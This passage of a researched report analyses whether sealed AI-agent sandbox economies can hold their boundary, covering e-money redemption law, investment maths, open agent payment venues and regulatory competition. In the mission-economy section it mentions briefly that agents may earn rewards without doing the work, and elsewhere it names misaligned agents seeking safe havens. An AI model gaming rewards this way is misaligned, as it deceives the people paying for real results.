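The strongest redemption rights today apply to digital money that people buy to make payments. The European Union's *Directive 2009/110/EC* (2009), usually called the E-Money Directive, defines electronic money as stored value that represents a claim on its issuer. The issuer must have created it in return for funds, for use in payments, and someone other than the issuer must accept it.

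Article 11 of the directive, *Issuance and Redeemability of Electronic Money*, requires the issuer to redeem electronic money at full face value whenever the holder asks. The issuer can charge a fee only in certain cases, and the fee must reflect its actual costs. According to the recitals of an earlier EU law, reproduced by Lexploria, electronic money has to be redeemable so that holders will trust it.

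But under the directive, the redemption rights of a business that accepts electronic money depend on its contract with the issuer, unlike those of a consumer. A deployer whose agent earns credits by selling services would be such a business. So even if the credits counted as electronic money, the data-cleaning firm might have only the redemption rights in its contract with the operator.

The firm could do better if the credits were tokens on a blockchain. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation covers e-money tokens, which are meant to hold a stable value against one official currency. *Article 49*, as published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, requires issuers to redeem these tokens at par at any time, normally without a fee. The article has no exception for businesses.

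The EU is replacing the E-Money Directive. Its governments and parliament reached a provisional agreement on new payment rules in November 2025 and expected to adopt them in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* (2026). The Commission's original proposal kept redemption at face value, according to Better Regulation's *Article 30 Issuance and redeemability of electronic money* (2023).

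US law depends more on what the issuer has promised. In the GENIUS Act of 2025, Congress defined a payment stablecoin as a digital asset for payments whose issuer is obliged to redeem it for a fixed amount of money and leads people to expect a stable value. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), issuers generally need a regulator's approval and must hold at least a dollar of safe reserves, such as cash or short-dated Treasury bills, for every dollar of stablecoins. Under the U.S. Code, they can pledge or reuse these reserves only for a few purposes, such as raising cash for redemptions.

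These rules help ensure that an issuer can keep a promise to redeem. They do not require an issuer to make that promise, so a closed credit issued without one falls outside the definition.

### The limited-network exclusion

Many closed currencies are also exempt from the EU rules because people can use them only in a limited network of shops or for a limited range of goods. The law firm Freshfields gives fuel cards, meal vouchers and store cards as examples. Another firm, CMS, notes that exemptions for limited networks can also apply to e-money tokens.

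Freshfields says the new payment rules keep this exclusion but make it depend partly on how many places accept the instrument and where they are. A sandbox in which 20 firms trade data services might well qualify. It would be harder to call the network limited once thousands of firms were selling everything from translation to legal research. An operator could therefore have to redeem its money as its market grew, even if no deployer had lobbied for this.

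EU countries can separately exempt small issuers, those with an average of no more than €5 million of electronic money outstanding, from the licensing, capital and safeguarding rules. But the directive does not let them waive the duty to redeem at par.

### Why operators prefer to stay closed

An operator has good legal reasons not to offer redemption. An electronic money institution in the EU needs a licence and at least €350,000 of initial capital. It must also keep its own capital at or above 2 percent of the money it has outstanding, and safeguard what customers have paid in. With €100 million outstanding, it would need €2 million of its own and could not lend out the customers' €100 million.

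A business that issues and redeems a convertible virtual currency can count as a money transmitter under 2013 guidance from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). It would then have to register, keep records and guard against money laundering. FinCEN treats a currency as convertible if it has an equivalent value in real currency or acts as a substitute for it, so an active unofficial market might weaken an operator's claim that its currency is closed. Gambling law can also discourage redemption, as Valve's defence of its closed wallet suggests.

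Coal companies once had a similar reason to refuse cash on demand. Federal laws of the 1860s banned private tokens meant to circulate as money. FEE explains that courts accepted scrip partly because holders could exchange it only for goods until payday, and that they treated tokens as illegal if holders could redeem them for lawful money on demand. Tennessee's law avoided this conflict by requiring employers to redeem scrip only on a payday or after 30 days.

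Redemption would be especially difficult for an operator that had given its credits away. Suppose it granted 10,000 credits to each of 1,000 users so that their agents could bid on equal terms. If a new law made credits redeemable at a dollar each, the operator would owe up to $10 million, though nobody had paid for the credits. Users could also cash out their grants without bidding for anything.

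### Would agent credits qualify?

No court or legislature appears to have decided whether a deployer can demand cash for agent credits, so any answer is an inference from these older cases. Redemption laws for scrip seem to have arisen where holders had little choice and had earned their scrip by working, where the loss on resale was easy to see, and where several groups complained together. Lawmakers may also act without most of these conditions, as they did with electronic money, because they want people to trust a new kind of money.

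Deployers would usually have more choice than miners did, since many could run their agents elsewhere. But the Tennessee courts found no proof that the Knoxville company had forced anyone to take coal orders; workers took them because they would otherwise have had to wait for their wages. Similarly, a small data-cleaning firm could join a sandbox freely and still have little bargaining power if most of the customers for data cleaning were there.

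How the deployer got its credits would also matter. Lawmakers have protected wages most firmly, then money that consumers paid in, and a company's trading income does not closely resemble either. Someone who lived on one agent's earnings would have a more sympathetic case, because the credits would in effect be their wages. The case for redeeming credits that the operator gave away would be the weakest.

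A resale market would give campaigners evidence. If credits sold for 80 cents on the dollar on a public website, a deployer could show a legislator exactly how much it lost by cashing out. An operator that suppressed the market would remove the quoted price but increase deployers' losses.

Others besides deployers might complain. Software companies outside the sandbox could object that deployers spent their earnings only with sellers inside, as British shopkeepers objected to employers' shops. Venues that paid in dollars might complain of unfair competition if closed credit let a rival operate more cheaply. Such a coalition could be effective, but an operator could argue that unrestricted redemption would let a crash among agents spread to everyone else. Campaigners against scrip did not face this argument, since a mine owner could hardly claim that paying miners in cash would endanger the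 public.

A possible compromise, based on Tennessee's waiting period, is for a legislature to let deployers redeem each credit at face value 30 days after earning it. The operator would then have a month to freeze false or stolen balances before paying out any dollars. The data-cleaning firm could manage the delay if it kept enough cash to cover a month's $3,000 model bill. The operator would still need enough dollars to redeem the credits after 30 days.

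## Would anyone invest in an agent economy that was fully sealed?

A redemption law gives deployers a way to take money out that the operator did not choose. An operator might try to close every way out, so that no money, software or data could leave. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". They support this only briefly, noting that agents will have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, which use ordinary money.

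### The argument behind the claim

The data-cleaning firm values a credit at 70 cents because it can use other agents' services, such as improving its website or checking its accounts. If nothing can leave the sandbox, those services can only help its agent earn more credits, which buy more services. The firm gets nothing it wants, so v falls to zero. It still has to pay its model provider in dollars, so it loses money for as long as it stays.

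This assumes that deployers expect the boundary to stay shut. A firm that thought the operator would open an exchange in three years might invest now, much as US multinationals built up offshore cash in the hope of another tax holiday.

The argument also assumes that whoever pays for the agents wants a return from the market, which isn't always true. The same paper suggests that firms in higher-risk sectors may have to test their agents in a sealed economy before using them elsewhere. A sealed sandbox would be useful for that, so the argument applies best to markets that have to attract firms on commercial terms. But letting nothing cross the boundary has a drawback even for testing. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues accept that full insulation would give strong protection, but say it "limits economic realism".

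### How much of the output must be worth something outside?

Let I be what a deployer spends now, and Y the value of what its agent produces inside the sandbox a year later. Let s be the share of Y that has value to the deployer outside, and r the yearly return it could earn elsewhere. It should invest if

sY/(1 + r) ≥ I

Suppose a firm invests $100 (I) in agents that produce $150 (Y) inside the agent economy. At an outside return of 10 percent (r), the firm could have turned its $100 into $110 elsewhere, so it must be able to take out at least 73 percent of the $150 (s = 0.73) to do as well. In a completely sealed economy s is zero, so the firm would lose its $100 no matter how productive the agents were.

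If the data-cleaning firm can use the services it buys in its outside business but cannot cash out, each credit is still worth 70 cents to it. Its 150 credits are worth $105, which is too small a gain to justify investing its $100. At 160 credits, they would be worth $112, and it should invest. A very productive sandbox can therefore attract investment even with a tighter boundary. If $100 of spending produced $300 of output, each credit would need to be worth only 37 cents to the firm (s = 0.37).

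The condition applies only to new spending, because a firm that has already spent its $100 cannot get it back. That firm will keep its agent running as long as the useful output covers the running costs. An operator that tightened the boundary might therefore see nobody leave for months and conclude that the change had done no harm, even though firms had stopped improving their agents.

### The hold-up problem

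Deployers also have to guess whether the exit will still be open when they need it. Suppose s is 0.9 if the operator keeps the exit open. If the operator closes it, s falls to 0.4 rather than zero, because the firm can still use some services itself. If p is the probability that the exit stays open, the firm's expected share is 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p), which reaches 0.73 only if p is at least two thirds.

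A promise from the operator would help, but the operator has less reason to keep it once firms have invested. To attract firms, the operator offers withdrawals at face value. A firm then spends $100 fitting its agent to the sandbox's file formats and rules, work that has no value elsewhere, and earns 150 credits, worth $150. If the operator then announces a 50 percent withdrawal fee, the firm can take $75 or leave the credits in the sandbox. It takes the $75, although it would never have invested on those terms. Economists call this a hold-up. A firm that expects one stays away, so an operator that cannot make a believable promise loses business.

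Contracts can reduce the danger. Klein (2009), in *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, describes how companies combine explicit terms with their reputations to make a hold-up harder and less profitable. In his example, before Fisher Body built capacity that only General Motors could use, General Motors agreed to buy all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years. A sandbox operator could similarly fix its withdrawal fee for several years and deposit dollars with a trustee to back the commitment.

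An operator that cares only about safety would not be tempted by the fee, but it might close the exit after a scare, and the firm would lose just as much. It also has a good reason not to make a binding promise to keep the exit open, because it might need to close it in an emergency. A queue like the one in the ClawCoin design could ease this conflict by letting the operator delay withdrawals in an emergency without reducing them.

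### A model of access rights

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a closely related hold-up problem. A person may want an AI agent to shop or send messages through their account on a digital platform, and the platform may want to forbid it. If the platform can block the agent after the agent's provider has spent money adapting it, the provider has less reason to spend that money.

In the model, the user, the agent provider and the platform each invest and then bargain over the gains. They divide the gains by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. The split therefore depends on what the user and provider could achieve without the platform's cooperation, even if all three reach a deal. If they could make $60 without it, the user and provider each get $10 more than they would if the platform could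 block the agent, and the platform gets $20 less.

Zhang and Xu compare platform control and user control with a third arrangement, certified delegation, in which the platform must admit any authorised agent that meets a safety standard but can refuse any other. The table shows their illustrative results in the model's units.

| Arrangement | Agent provider's investment | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
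| Platform control | 1.01 | 8.78 |
| User control | 1.08 | 8.99 |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.86 |
| Best possible | 1.89 | 10.90 |

Certification seems to almost double investment mainly because the standard requires an investment of 1.96, which Zhang and Xu acknowledge is more than the provider would choose without something extra, such as a subsidy. Moving from platform control to user control is a better measure of the hold-up, and it raises investment by only 7 percent. Most of the shortfall arises because the provider pays all of its own costs but shares the gains, whoever controls access.

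Platform control reduced investment in all 14 versions of the model that were run. That result had already been derived from the model's assumptions, so the runs add little independent support.

The model covers access to accounts, not currencies or withdrawals, and its numbers are illustrative rather than estimated from real markets. It applies better to a sandbox with an exit that the operator might close than to one with no exit, because the parties need some gain to bargain over. It is useful here mainly for showing the direction of the effect, which agrees with the finding that US multinationals invested less in countries with capital controls. The effect could well be larger for withdrawals, because a deployer may have no other way to get value from its credits, whereas someone whose shopping agent is blocked can still shop by hand.

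Certified delegation also suggests a compromise over withdrawals. A deployer that kept proper records and passed a safety review would have a right to withdraw, and the operator could suspend that right only for a documented reason and a limited time. Much would depend on how strict the standard was. In the model, certification did better than both alternatives over only about 17 percent of the range of standards tested, because a lax standard leaves too much risk and a strict one drives agents away. An operator that set the standard itself could also make it impossible to meet. Zhang and Xu see the same conflict of interest in platforms, and favour independent auditors under public oversight where a platform competes with the agents it judges.

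### What can leave besides money

A deployer can profit from a sandbox without receiving any cash from it. Suppose a software company spends $100 on an agent that tests other firms' programs. The agent earns 150 credits, and the company uses them to buy security checks on its own product. If it would have paid $130 for the same checks elsewhere, s is 0.87, well above the 0.73 the company needs.

Research could work the same way. In a scenario from Tomašev and colleagues, agents doing science for different organisations pay one another for laboratory resources, data and simulators. A university that wanted a new material might not mind that its leftover credits were worthless outside the economy, as long as it could publish the recipe.

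An agent's experience could also be valuable outside the sandbox. An agent that has handled 10,000 jobs may have records that its owner could use to train a better agent for outside customers. Copying the records costs almost nothing, and the original agent can keep working in the sandbox. The operator could forbid the export of records and erase an agent's memory when it left, but the owner would still remember which services had sold well and at what prices. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes simulated economies in which firms could test decisions about pricing, hiring and market entry before making them in the real economy. Users could learn from such a market even if it let no payments or files out, as long as they could watch it.

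Credits that pay for computing are harder to classify. The data-cleaning firm might pay its $3,000 model bill with 3,000 credits. If it can use that computing only inside the sandbox, it breaks even in dollars, which gives it a reason to stay but little reason to join. If it can use the computing for its other business, it has received something worth $3,000 outside the sandbox.

### A closed currency that buys real food

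Feeding America, a US network of food banks, has run a market with its own currency, called shares, since 2005. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, reports that more than 200 food banks use shares to bid for truckloads of donated food, and that the market allocates about 300 million pounds a year. Feeding America gives more shares to food banks in needier areas. The auction was still running twice a day in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

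The old system offered each load to whichever food bank was furthest below its target. Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2015), an earlier draft, recounts that the system offered potatoes to an Idaho food bank that already had a warehouse full of them. Feeding America didn't want to charge real money instead, because the food banks in the poorest areas might be the least able to raise it. A separate currency let Feeding America decide how much each food bank could spend.

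Food banks can also earn shares by selling food they obtained elsewhere. In the first seven months they sold 12 million pounds of it, at almost twice the average price per pound. They accepted a currency meant for buying other food in place of food they could have handed out, because the other food was more useful to them. Total supply rose by 50 million pounds over the same months, though Prendergast finds it hard to say how much of that was due to the auction.

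This is good evidence that people will supply valuable goods for a currency they cannot cash out, but the food banks had advantages deployers would lack. They are charities that want food rather than profit, outside donors provide most of what they bid for, and they receive new shares every day whether or not they sell anything. Their auction system may also be a rare success, since Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor* calls it the only successful one with "monopoly money" that its author knows of.

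Although the currency is closed, value still leaves the market, because every winning bid sends out food worth real dollars. An agent economy that let useful work leave would be open in the same way. A firm that spent 10,000 credits on software licences for its own use, for example, would save the cash it would otherwise have spent on them. Refusing cash-outs would still slow the spread of a financial crash, but value would keep leaving through the work, so the leakage problem would remain.

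### Paying people to take part

Players put time and money into games with no official way to cash out because they enjoy them. Enjoyment would not attract deployers, who run agents to earn money. A few hobbyists might run agents in a sealed market for fun, but they are unlikely to supply the steady, dull services that businesses need.

A sponsor could pay instead. The UK research agency ARIA is building an Arena in which AI agents will run autonomous organisations in a small economy. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the wider programme has nearly £50 million in funding, and the strongest teams will share a multi-million-pound prize pool. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists a contract of up to £10 million to design and build the Arena, which ARIA expects to open in early 2027. Anyone in the world will be able to compete, according to ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026).

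The Arena won't be sealed, because the agents will sell real products and services. But the same kind of prize could attract teams to a sealed market. Suppose a team spends £100,000, gets its result a year later, and needs a 10 percent return. A one-in-ten chance of winning £1.1 million would let it break even on average, without taking anything out of the market.

The sponsor would have to choose carefully what to reward. If it gave the prize to whoever held the most credits, teams could buy credits from one another for cash, which would give the closed currency a dollar price. A prize for finding security flaws would avoid this.

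Governments could also sponsor what Tomašev and colleagues call mission economies, markets that direct agents towards a public goal such as slowing climate change or preventing pandemics. The term comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's earlier work on how governments can shape markets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with small pilots, such as running a university campus's energy grid or sharing out water in a farming district.

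If a government paid firms in dollars for useful results, the firms could ignore the value of their credits. But the government would have to judge those results well, because agents may find ways to earn the reward without doing the work. Tomašev and colleagues also concede that mission-led policies have yet to succeed in many of the areas where people have proposed them. The criticisms they cite include that governments pick favoured companies and that progress on one goal can damage another.

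A mission economy couldn't be completely sealed either. Government money can remove the deployer's need to cash out, but the public would still need the results. A vaccine design has to leave the sandbox to protect anyone, and agents managing a real energy grid have to send it instructions.

If 1,000 firms each had a monthly model bill of $3,000, a sponsor would have to pay $36 million a year to cover those bills alone. That may be reasonable for a trial, but a permanent economy would need a sponsor willing to pay every year, whatever the market produced.

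### Which activities would remain?

A completely sealed economy would suit people who want to learn from it, such as researchers testing market rules, companies rehearsing a strategy and teachers running demonstrations. It could also attract firms that had to pass a test there before a regulator let them sell elsewhere. Their return would be the permit, which may be worth far more than anything their agents earn during the test.

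If the operator let work leave the market but not money, the market would be more like a barter club. It would suit a company that sold 5,000 credits' worth of translation a month and needed software testing worth about the same. Large companies with varied needs would find it easier to balance their sales and purchases than small ones that do a single job.

Doubt about whether the exit will stay open would hurt long projects most. Suppose a firm can take out everything it produces while the exit is open, and nothing after it closes. If the exit is certain to stay open and the firm requires a return of 10 percent a year, a $100 project must produce $110 if it pays off after one year, or $161 if it pays off after five. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that the operator will close the exit for good, those figures rise to $122 and $273. Firms would still set up simple agents for quick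 jobs, but they would be reluctant to spend years building specialised ones.

The economy would also lose firms that sell a lot and need little. If the data-cleaning firm earns 5,000 credits a month and can find only 1,000 credits' worth of services it wants, the other 4,000 pile up unused. Its customers may be happy with closed credit, because they spend theirs on clean data, but they would have to find another supplier when the firm left.

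## Would deployers move their agents to more open venues?

A firm that leaves a closed market can put its agent to work somewhere that pays in dollars, or in digital tokens it can easily exchange for dollars. Several such venues opened in 2026, and the better their terms are, the less the operator of a closed market can demand of its deployers.

### Venues that pay in dollars

The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a test version of its OKX AI marketplace on 30 June 2026. A company representative called it "Upwork for Agents", after the freelance site, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work* (2026). Owners list their agents' services and prices in one section, and agents post jobs for other agents in another. Buyers pay in stablecoins, so a seller can turn its earnings into dollars without asking the marketplace to redeem them.

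The first services were simple. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* mentions a security check on crypto wallets and a market data feed that charges by the query. For more complex work, OKX plans to hold the buyer's payment in escrow until the seller delivers, but Sandmark's *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* reported that escrow and dispute resolution were still "coming soon". A firm that cleans hospital records might want both in place before moving its agents there.

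Agents can also trade without a marketplace by using a payment protocol, which is a shared set of rules for requesting and sending money. The most widely used is x402, which Coinbase launched in May 2025. An agent requests something from a website, the site replies with a price, and the agent repeats its request with a signed payment attached. Another company then checks the payment and records it on a blockchain. Stripe and Tempo's Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) does a similar job. OKX has built its own protocol on these two, and promises sellers in its documentation that they don't need to register.

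Exchanges also compete to attract agents that trade. The Block's *Binance Intelligence*, which relies on data from Binance, describes how the exchange keeps agents in separate sub-accounts and lets only their human owners withdraw money from the platform. An operator can therefore restrict an agent closely without trapping its owner's money, although the owner could still withdraw the proceeds of a failure.

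### Usage and forecasts

Promoters expect these markets to become enormous. OKX's marketing chief thinks "agentic commerce" could be worth a trillion dollars within five years, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). A report co-written by Coinbase cites a McKinsey forecast of $3 trillion to $5 trillion by 2030, according to The Block's *Stablecoins move over $400 million per hour on average* (2026). But that forecast covers consumer purchases in which an AI agent plays some part, so it is weak evidence of how much agents will pay one another.

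Current usage is tiny by comparison. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, traced $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. He removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then tried to separate agents from ordinary scripts, and concluded that agents made between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of the remaining payments. The range could be too low because his tests classify an address as a script if it keeps paying the same price, which an agent with a single task might also do.

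Coinbase's figures for x402 show that a headline number can mislead. Coinbase put annual volume near $600 million, according to Blockport's *OKX launches Agent Payments Protocol for AI payments*, but around April 2026 it put the total for all payments so far at $50 million, according to TFTC. The table compares the claimed annual rate with independent counts and a count in *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which Visa paid for.

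| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| x402, annual rate claimed by Coinbase | near $600 million | Blockport |
| x402, all payments traced since May 2025 | $52.7 million | Hodge |
| x402, after removing suspect payments | $25.6 million | Hodge |
| x402, payments that look like agents' | $0.15–1.9 million | Calculated from Hodge |
| x402, to April 2026, without fake and test payments | $15.0 million | Visa |
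| MPP, first few weeks | about $25,000 | Visa |

The $25.6 million is about $1.6 million a month. If all of it went to firms like the data-cleaning firm, each earning $5,000 a month, it would support about 320 of them. Hodge estimates that the payments agents make total only $5,000 to $11,000 a month, enough to support one or two such firms.

Counts of registered agents are an even poorer guide. Moltbook is a social site for agents that grew up alongside OpenClaw, free software for running one's own agents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) repeats an estimate that Moltbook had more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700 were active over three weeks. Posting on a social site also earns an agent's owner nothing. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* is closer to a measure of paid work. It counts about 414,000 jobs between agents on the blockchain Base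 and a total of $1 million settled between agents. ASPERN is a little-known data site, so these figures need checking against another source.

There are some signs of regular use. The analysis firm Chainalysis looked at wallets that had paid through x402 on at least two days. According to *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, 70.6 percent of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025 received more money within 30 days, as did 89.3 percent of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* reports that the typical wait between funding a wallet and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. Owners who are free to choose seem to put money into an agent's wallet when the agent has something to buy and keep the rest elsewhere.

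But a deployer does not have to sell to other agents, and for many deployers the main alternative to a sandbox may be the existing economy. More than 87 percent of the x402 payments that Chainalysis counted on Base were for ten cents or less, an amount that suits a price query better than a $40 file-cleaning job. The data-cleaning firm could instead offer its agent's work on an ordinary freelance site, where people pay by card.

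### When does moving pay?

Suppose that for the same running cost a sealed venue yields 130 credits and an open one yields $110. If each credit is worth 60 cents to the deployer, the sealed venue's yield is worth $78, so the open venue is better by $32. The deployer should move unless moving costs more than $32. In general, let n be the number of credits, v the inside value of each, m the money the open venue yields and K the cost of switching. Moving is worthwhile when

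m − vn > K

If switching costs nothing, the deployer stays only if a credit is worth at least 110/130 of a dollar, or about 85 cents. A switching cost of $20 lowers that threshold to 69 cents. An operator can also keep the deployer by letting it cash out, and may have to. If the deployer could sell credits at a 20 percent discount, the 130 credits would bring in $104, and the open venue's advantage would shrink to $6.

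The $32 matters more if the firm expects to gain it repeatedly, because the firm pays the switching cost only once. If it would gain $32 at the end of each of the next three years and could earn 10 percent on its money elsewhere, those gains are worth about $80 today.

A firm can also copy its agent and run one copy in each venue. If the data-cleaning firm's second copy made a profit in an open venue, the firm could put those dollars toward the model bills for both copies and would press the sandbox operator less urgently for cash. But the same firm would then own agents in both markets, so if it failed after heavy losses in the open venue, its agent would disappear from the sandbox too.

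The $110 may not last, either, because every deployer that moves to the open venue brings another agent to compete for the work there. In a simulated job market described in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026), agents kept cutting their prices once they could see the previous round's winning prices. An open market with public prices could have the same effect. Unless new customers also arrive, the open venue's advantage should shrink as agents move there, until the next deployer has no reason to move.

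### Reputation, integrations and customers

A deployer that moves may lose its agent's reputation, the work it put into connecting the agent to the old venue's systems, and its customers. The simulation by Chiu and colleagues gives a way to estimate the first of these. Its marketplace scores each bid on reputation and price together. If q is the agent's reputation, from 0 to 1, and x is its price as a fraction of the client's budget, the standard score is

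q^0.6 × x^(−0.4)

A newcomer with a weaker reputation can therefore match an established rival's score by charging less. An agent's reputation moves towards the quality of its work, with the latest jobs counting most. The table follows an agent whose work always rates 0.9 and whose reputation in the new venue starts at 0.5. The last column shows the most it can charge and still match the score of an otherwise identical, established agent that charges $40. The table uses settings from one of the paper's experiments, but the starting reputation and the $40 price are assumptions.

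| Jobs done in the new venue | Reputation | Price that matches the established agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | $18 |
| 1 | 0.70 | $30 |
| 5 | 0.82 | $38 |
| 10 | 0.84 | $39 |

The agent gives up about $53 in total over its first ten jobs. The data-cleaning firm does 125 jobs a month, so under these assumptions, the loss of the agent's reputation would hardly discourage the firm from moving it. But real clients may be much slower to trust a newcomer. A hospital might reasonably refuse an agent with fewer than a hundred completed jobs at any price.

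Moving late could cost more. In the same simulation, agents with the best reputations won a disproportionate share of the work when each agent could take on many jobs at once, as software can. With only one type of job, a single agent could dominate the market. Inequality fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64, on a scale where 0 means an equal division. A data-cleaning agent that arrived after a rival had taken most of the data-cleaning work might never earn its $110.

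Shared technical standards make it easier to reconnect an agent elsewhere. An agent that can pay through x402 on one blockchain needs few changes to do so on another, and nearly all x402 payments use the same stablecoin, USDC. Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (August 2026) reported that most of the growth in genuine payments was now on Polygon instead of Base, where the market had started. Some of that growth may have come from new users, and neither blockchain stops users from taking their money out. Still, it suggests that a venue's early lead does not last long when its rivals support the same tools.

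A firm that leaves a sandbox may find its customers the hardest thing to replace. Its buyers there are other agents with credits, and they cannot follow it to a venue that charges dollars unless their owners have dollars. A firm that sells mostly to outside businesses would lose less by moving, since a customer such as a hospital can pay the same supplier at any venue.

### Records that an agent can take with it

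An agent with a portable record would not have to start again at 0.5. The Ethereum project's page *AI agents* describes ERC-8004, a standard for public registries where agents can keep an identity and collect feedback from different applications. A buyer in a new venue could look up what earlier clients had written. OKX gives each agent one identity for all its work, but it built that identity to carry a reputation between its own services. If no other venue accepts the identity, it makes leaving OKX harder.

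So far, the open records seem too weak to help much. ASPERN found that ten addresses had written 38 percent of 817,827 agent ratings, and that 89 percent of rated agents had only one rater. An owner could easily praise its own agent from a second address. Hodge adds that most participants do not use the registries to declare who owns an agent, and that nobody verifies the declarations owners do make.

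A strict sandbox could keep better records, because the operator would know the legal owner behind every agent and could spot firms that rated themselves. But more trustworthy records would also be more useful to agents looking for work elsewhere, so good identity checks could make it easier for the sandbox's best deployers to leave. The operator could refuse to let deployers export their records, but firms that foresaw this would be warier of joining.

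### Why one operator cannot hold the boundary alone

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a "controllable design variable", but one that no single actor controls. They cite a 1973 article by the economist Thomas Schelling that uses ice hockey helmets as an example. A player without a helmet has a slight advantage, so players may leave their helmets off even though all of them would prefer a rule requiring helmets.

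A deployer that leaves a sandbox is in a similar position. It counts its own $32 gain but not the losses to the remaining firms, whose credits are worth less because there are fewer services to buy with them.

A sandbox could also look stable and then empty quickly. Suppose 100 firms each make $78 inside, while each firm in the open venue makes $60 plus $1 for every firm that has moved there, because more firms attract more customers. The first firm to leave would make only $61, so no firm leaves alone. If 20 firms moved together, each would make $80, and every firm still inside would then make more by following. In this example, a few large deployers acting together could lead the rest to leave.

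An operator that tightens its own boundary may therefore make the agent economy as a whole more permeable. If it hosts half of all agent activity and new restrictions drive most of that activity to open venues, its sandbox is better insulated but covers much less agent activity.

Tomašev and colleagues also recommend tools that would make leaving easier. *Virtual Agent Economies* favours verifiable credentials, an open standard for digital certificates that an agent could show in any venue that accepted them. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for standards that let agents from different systems work together, but it also warns that if such standards make connecting agents almost effortless, the agent economy could become more complex faster than anyone builds the safeguards.

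They propose common rules as well as common technology. They want international agreements requiring every agent market to meet basic safety standards, with no safe havens for misaligned agents and possibly with ways to verify that countries comply. Under such an agreement, a deployer could not escape an audit by moving to another country. They leave open whether agent markets would cross borders freely or stay within national economies.

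However, common safety standards alone would not keep deployers in a closed sandbox. Two venues could have the same audits and identity checks while one paid in closed credit and the other in dollars. The firm in the earlier example would still gain $32 by moving to the one that paid dollars. To remove that gain, the agreement would also have to limit how freely venues exchanged credits for money. Governments that wanted to attract agent businesses might be reluctant to sign it.

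### Do rule-makers compete by being lax?

American lawyers have argued about a similar question for half a century. A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law largely governs the relationship between its managers and shareholders. Many large companies choose Delaware, which earns substantial fees as a result. In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that this led to a race to the bottom. Managers strongly influenced where a company incorporated, so a state that wanted the fees had reason to write laws that favoured managers over shareholders. He wanted federal minimum standards to limit the race.

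Roberta Romano, another law professor, defended competition between states. She argued that if a state's law let managers exploit shareholders, investors would pay less for shares of companies incorporated there, so managers would have a reason to choose better law. She also argued that Delaware's dependence on the fees made its promises believable, because it would lose much of its income if companies left. A sandbox operator that depended on fees from deployers would have a similar reason not to raise its withdrawal charge after they had invested.

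Stock markets offer some evidence that strict venues can win. In 2004 Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz found that foreign companies whose shares also traded in the United States were worth more, relative to their assets, than other companies from the same countries. The gap was widest for companies on the major US exchanges, which had the strictest disclosure rules. One explanation is that accepting strict rules reassures investors that a company's controlling owners will not take their money. But stronger companies may also be more likely to list in the United States, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

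Later research is mixed. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz found in 2009 that the advantage of a New York listing had survived the stricter Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. But Kate Litvak found that foreign companies subject to the act lost value relative to similar companies as Congress moved towards passing it. Investors may value strict rules only up to the point where adding more costs too much.

Both sides of this debate can be right about agent venues, depending on who bears the risk. Suppose a deployer earns $110 in either a lax open venue or a strict one, but has to pay $10 for audits in the strict one. If the audits protect buyers from bad work, buyers might pay 20 percent more, so the deployer would make $122 in the strict venue and choose it willingly. If the audits only reduce the chance that a failure spreads to outsiders, buyers have no reason to pay extra, so the deployer would make $100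 in the strict venue and prefer the lax one.

Romano's investors could protect themselves by paying less for shares. Households that might suffer in a crash among agents cannot do the same, because they buy nothing from the venue. *Distributional AGI Safety* raises the related concern that thorough safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so agents that run them may lose business to those that do not. It proposes safety certificates that would let certified agents charge more, which should work best where the buyer benefits from the safety.

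Operators would therefore probably compete on trust where a bad job could do the buyer serious harm and the buyer cannot easily judge the work in advance, as with hospital records. They would compete more on openness for cheap, standard services such as price queries, where a buyer risks a few cents and can go elsewhere next time. New venues would also tend to stress openness, because they need to attract deployers before they have a track record.

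A closed sandbox would struggle to attract deployers on trust alone, because an open venue can have strict audits too. With each credit worth 60 cents, the sandbox would have to yield 184 credits instead of 130 to match the open venue's $110. It might do this if it had customers that no other venue could reach, or if a regulator required certain agents to work there.

Insurance could make deployers take some account of the risk to outsiders. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that insurers charge according to how risky an agent's work is. If a deployer had to insure against harm to others, and the insurer charged $15 more for an agent in the lax venue, that venue would yield $95, less than the strict one's $100. But the insurer would have to judge the danger reasonably well, and there has not yet been a major crash among trading agents to base a premium on.

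## Could the largest account holders capture the operator?

A deployer that could move its agent to an open venue may prefer to stay and get the rules changed. If it owns a large share of the credits, it has a lot to gain from a change, and the operator has a lot to lose if the deployer leaves. Economists call it "capture" when a body meant to restrain a group ends up serving it. The classic work on capture is about governments, but much of the reasoning applies to any operator whose rules are worth money to its users.

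### Who would pay for a campaign?

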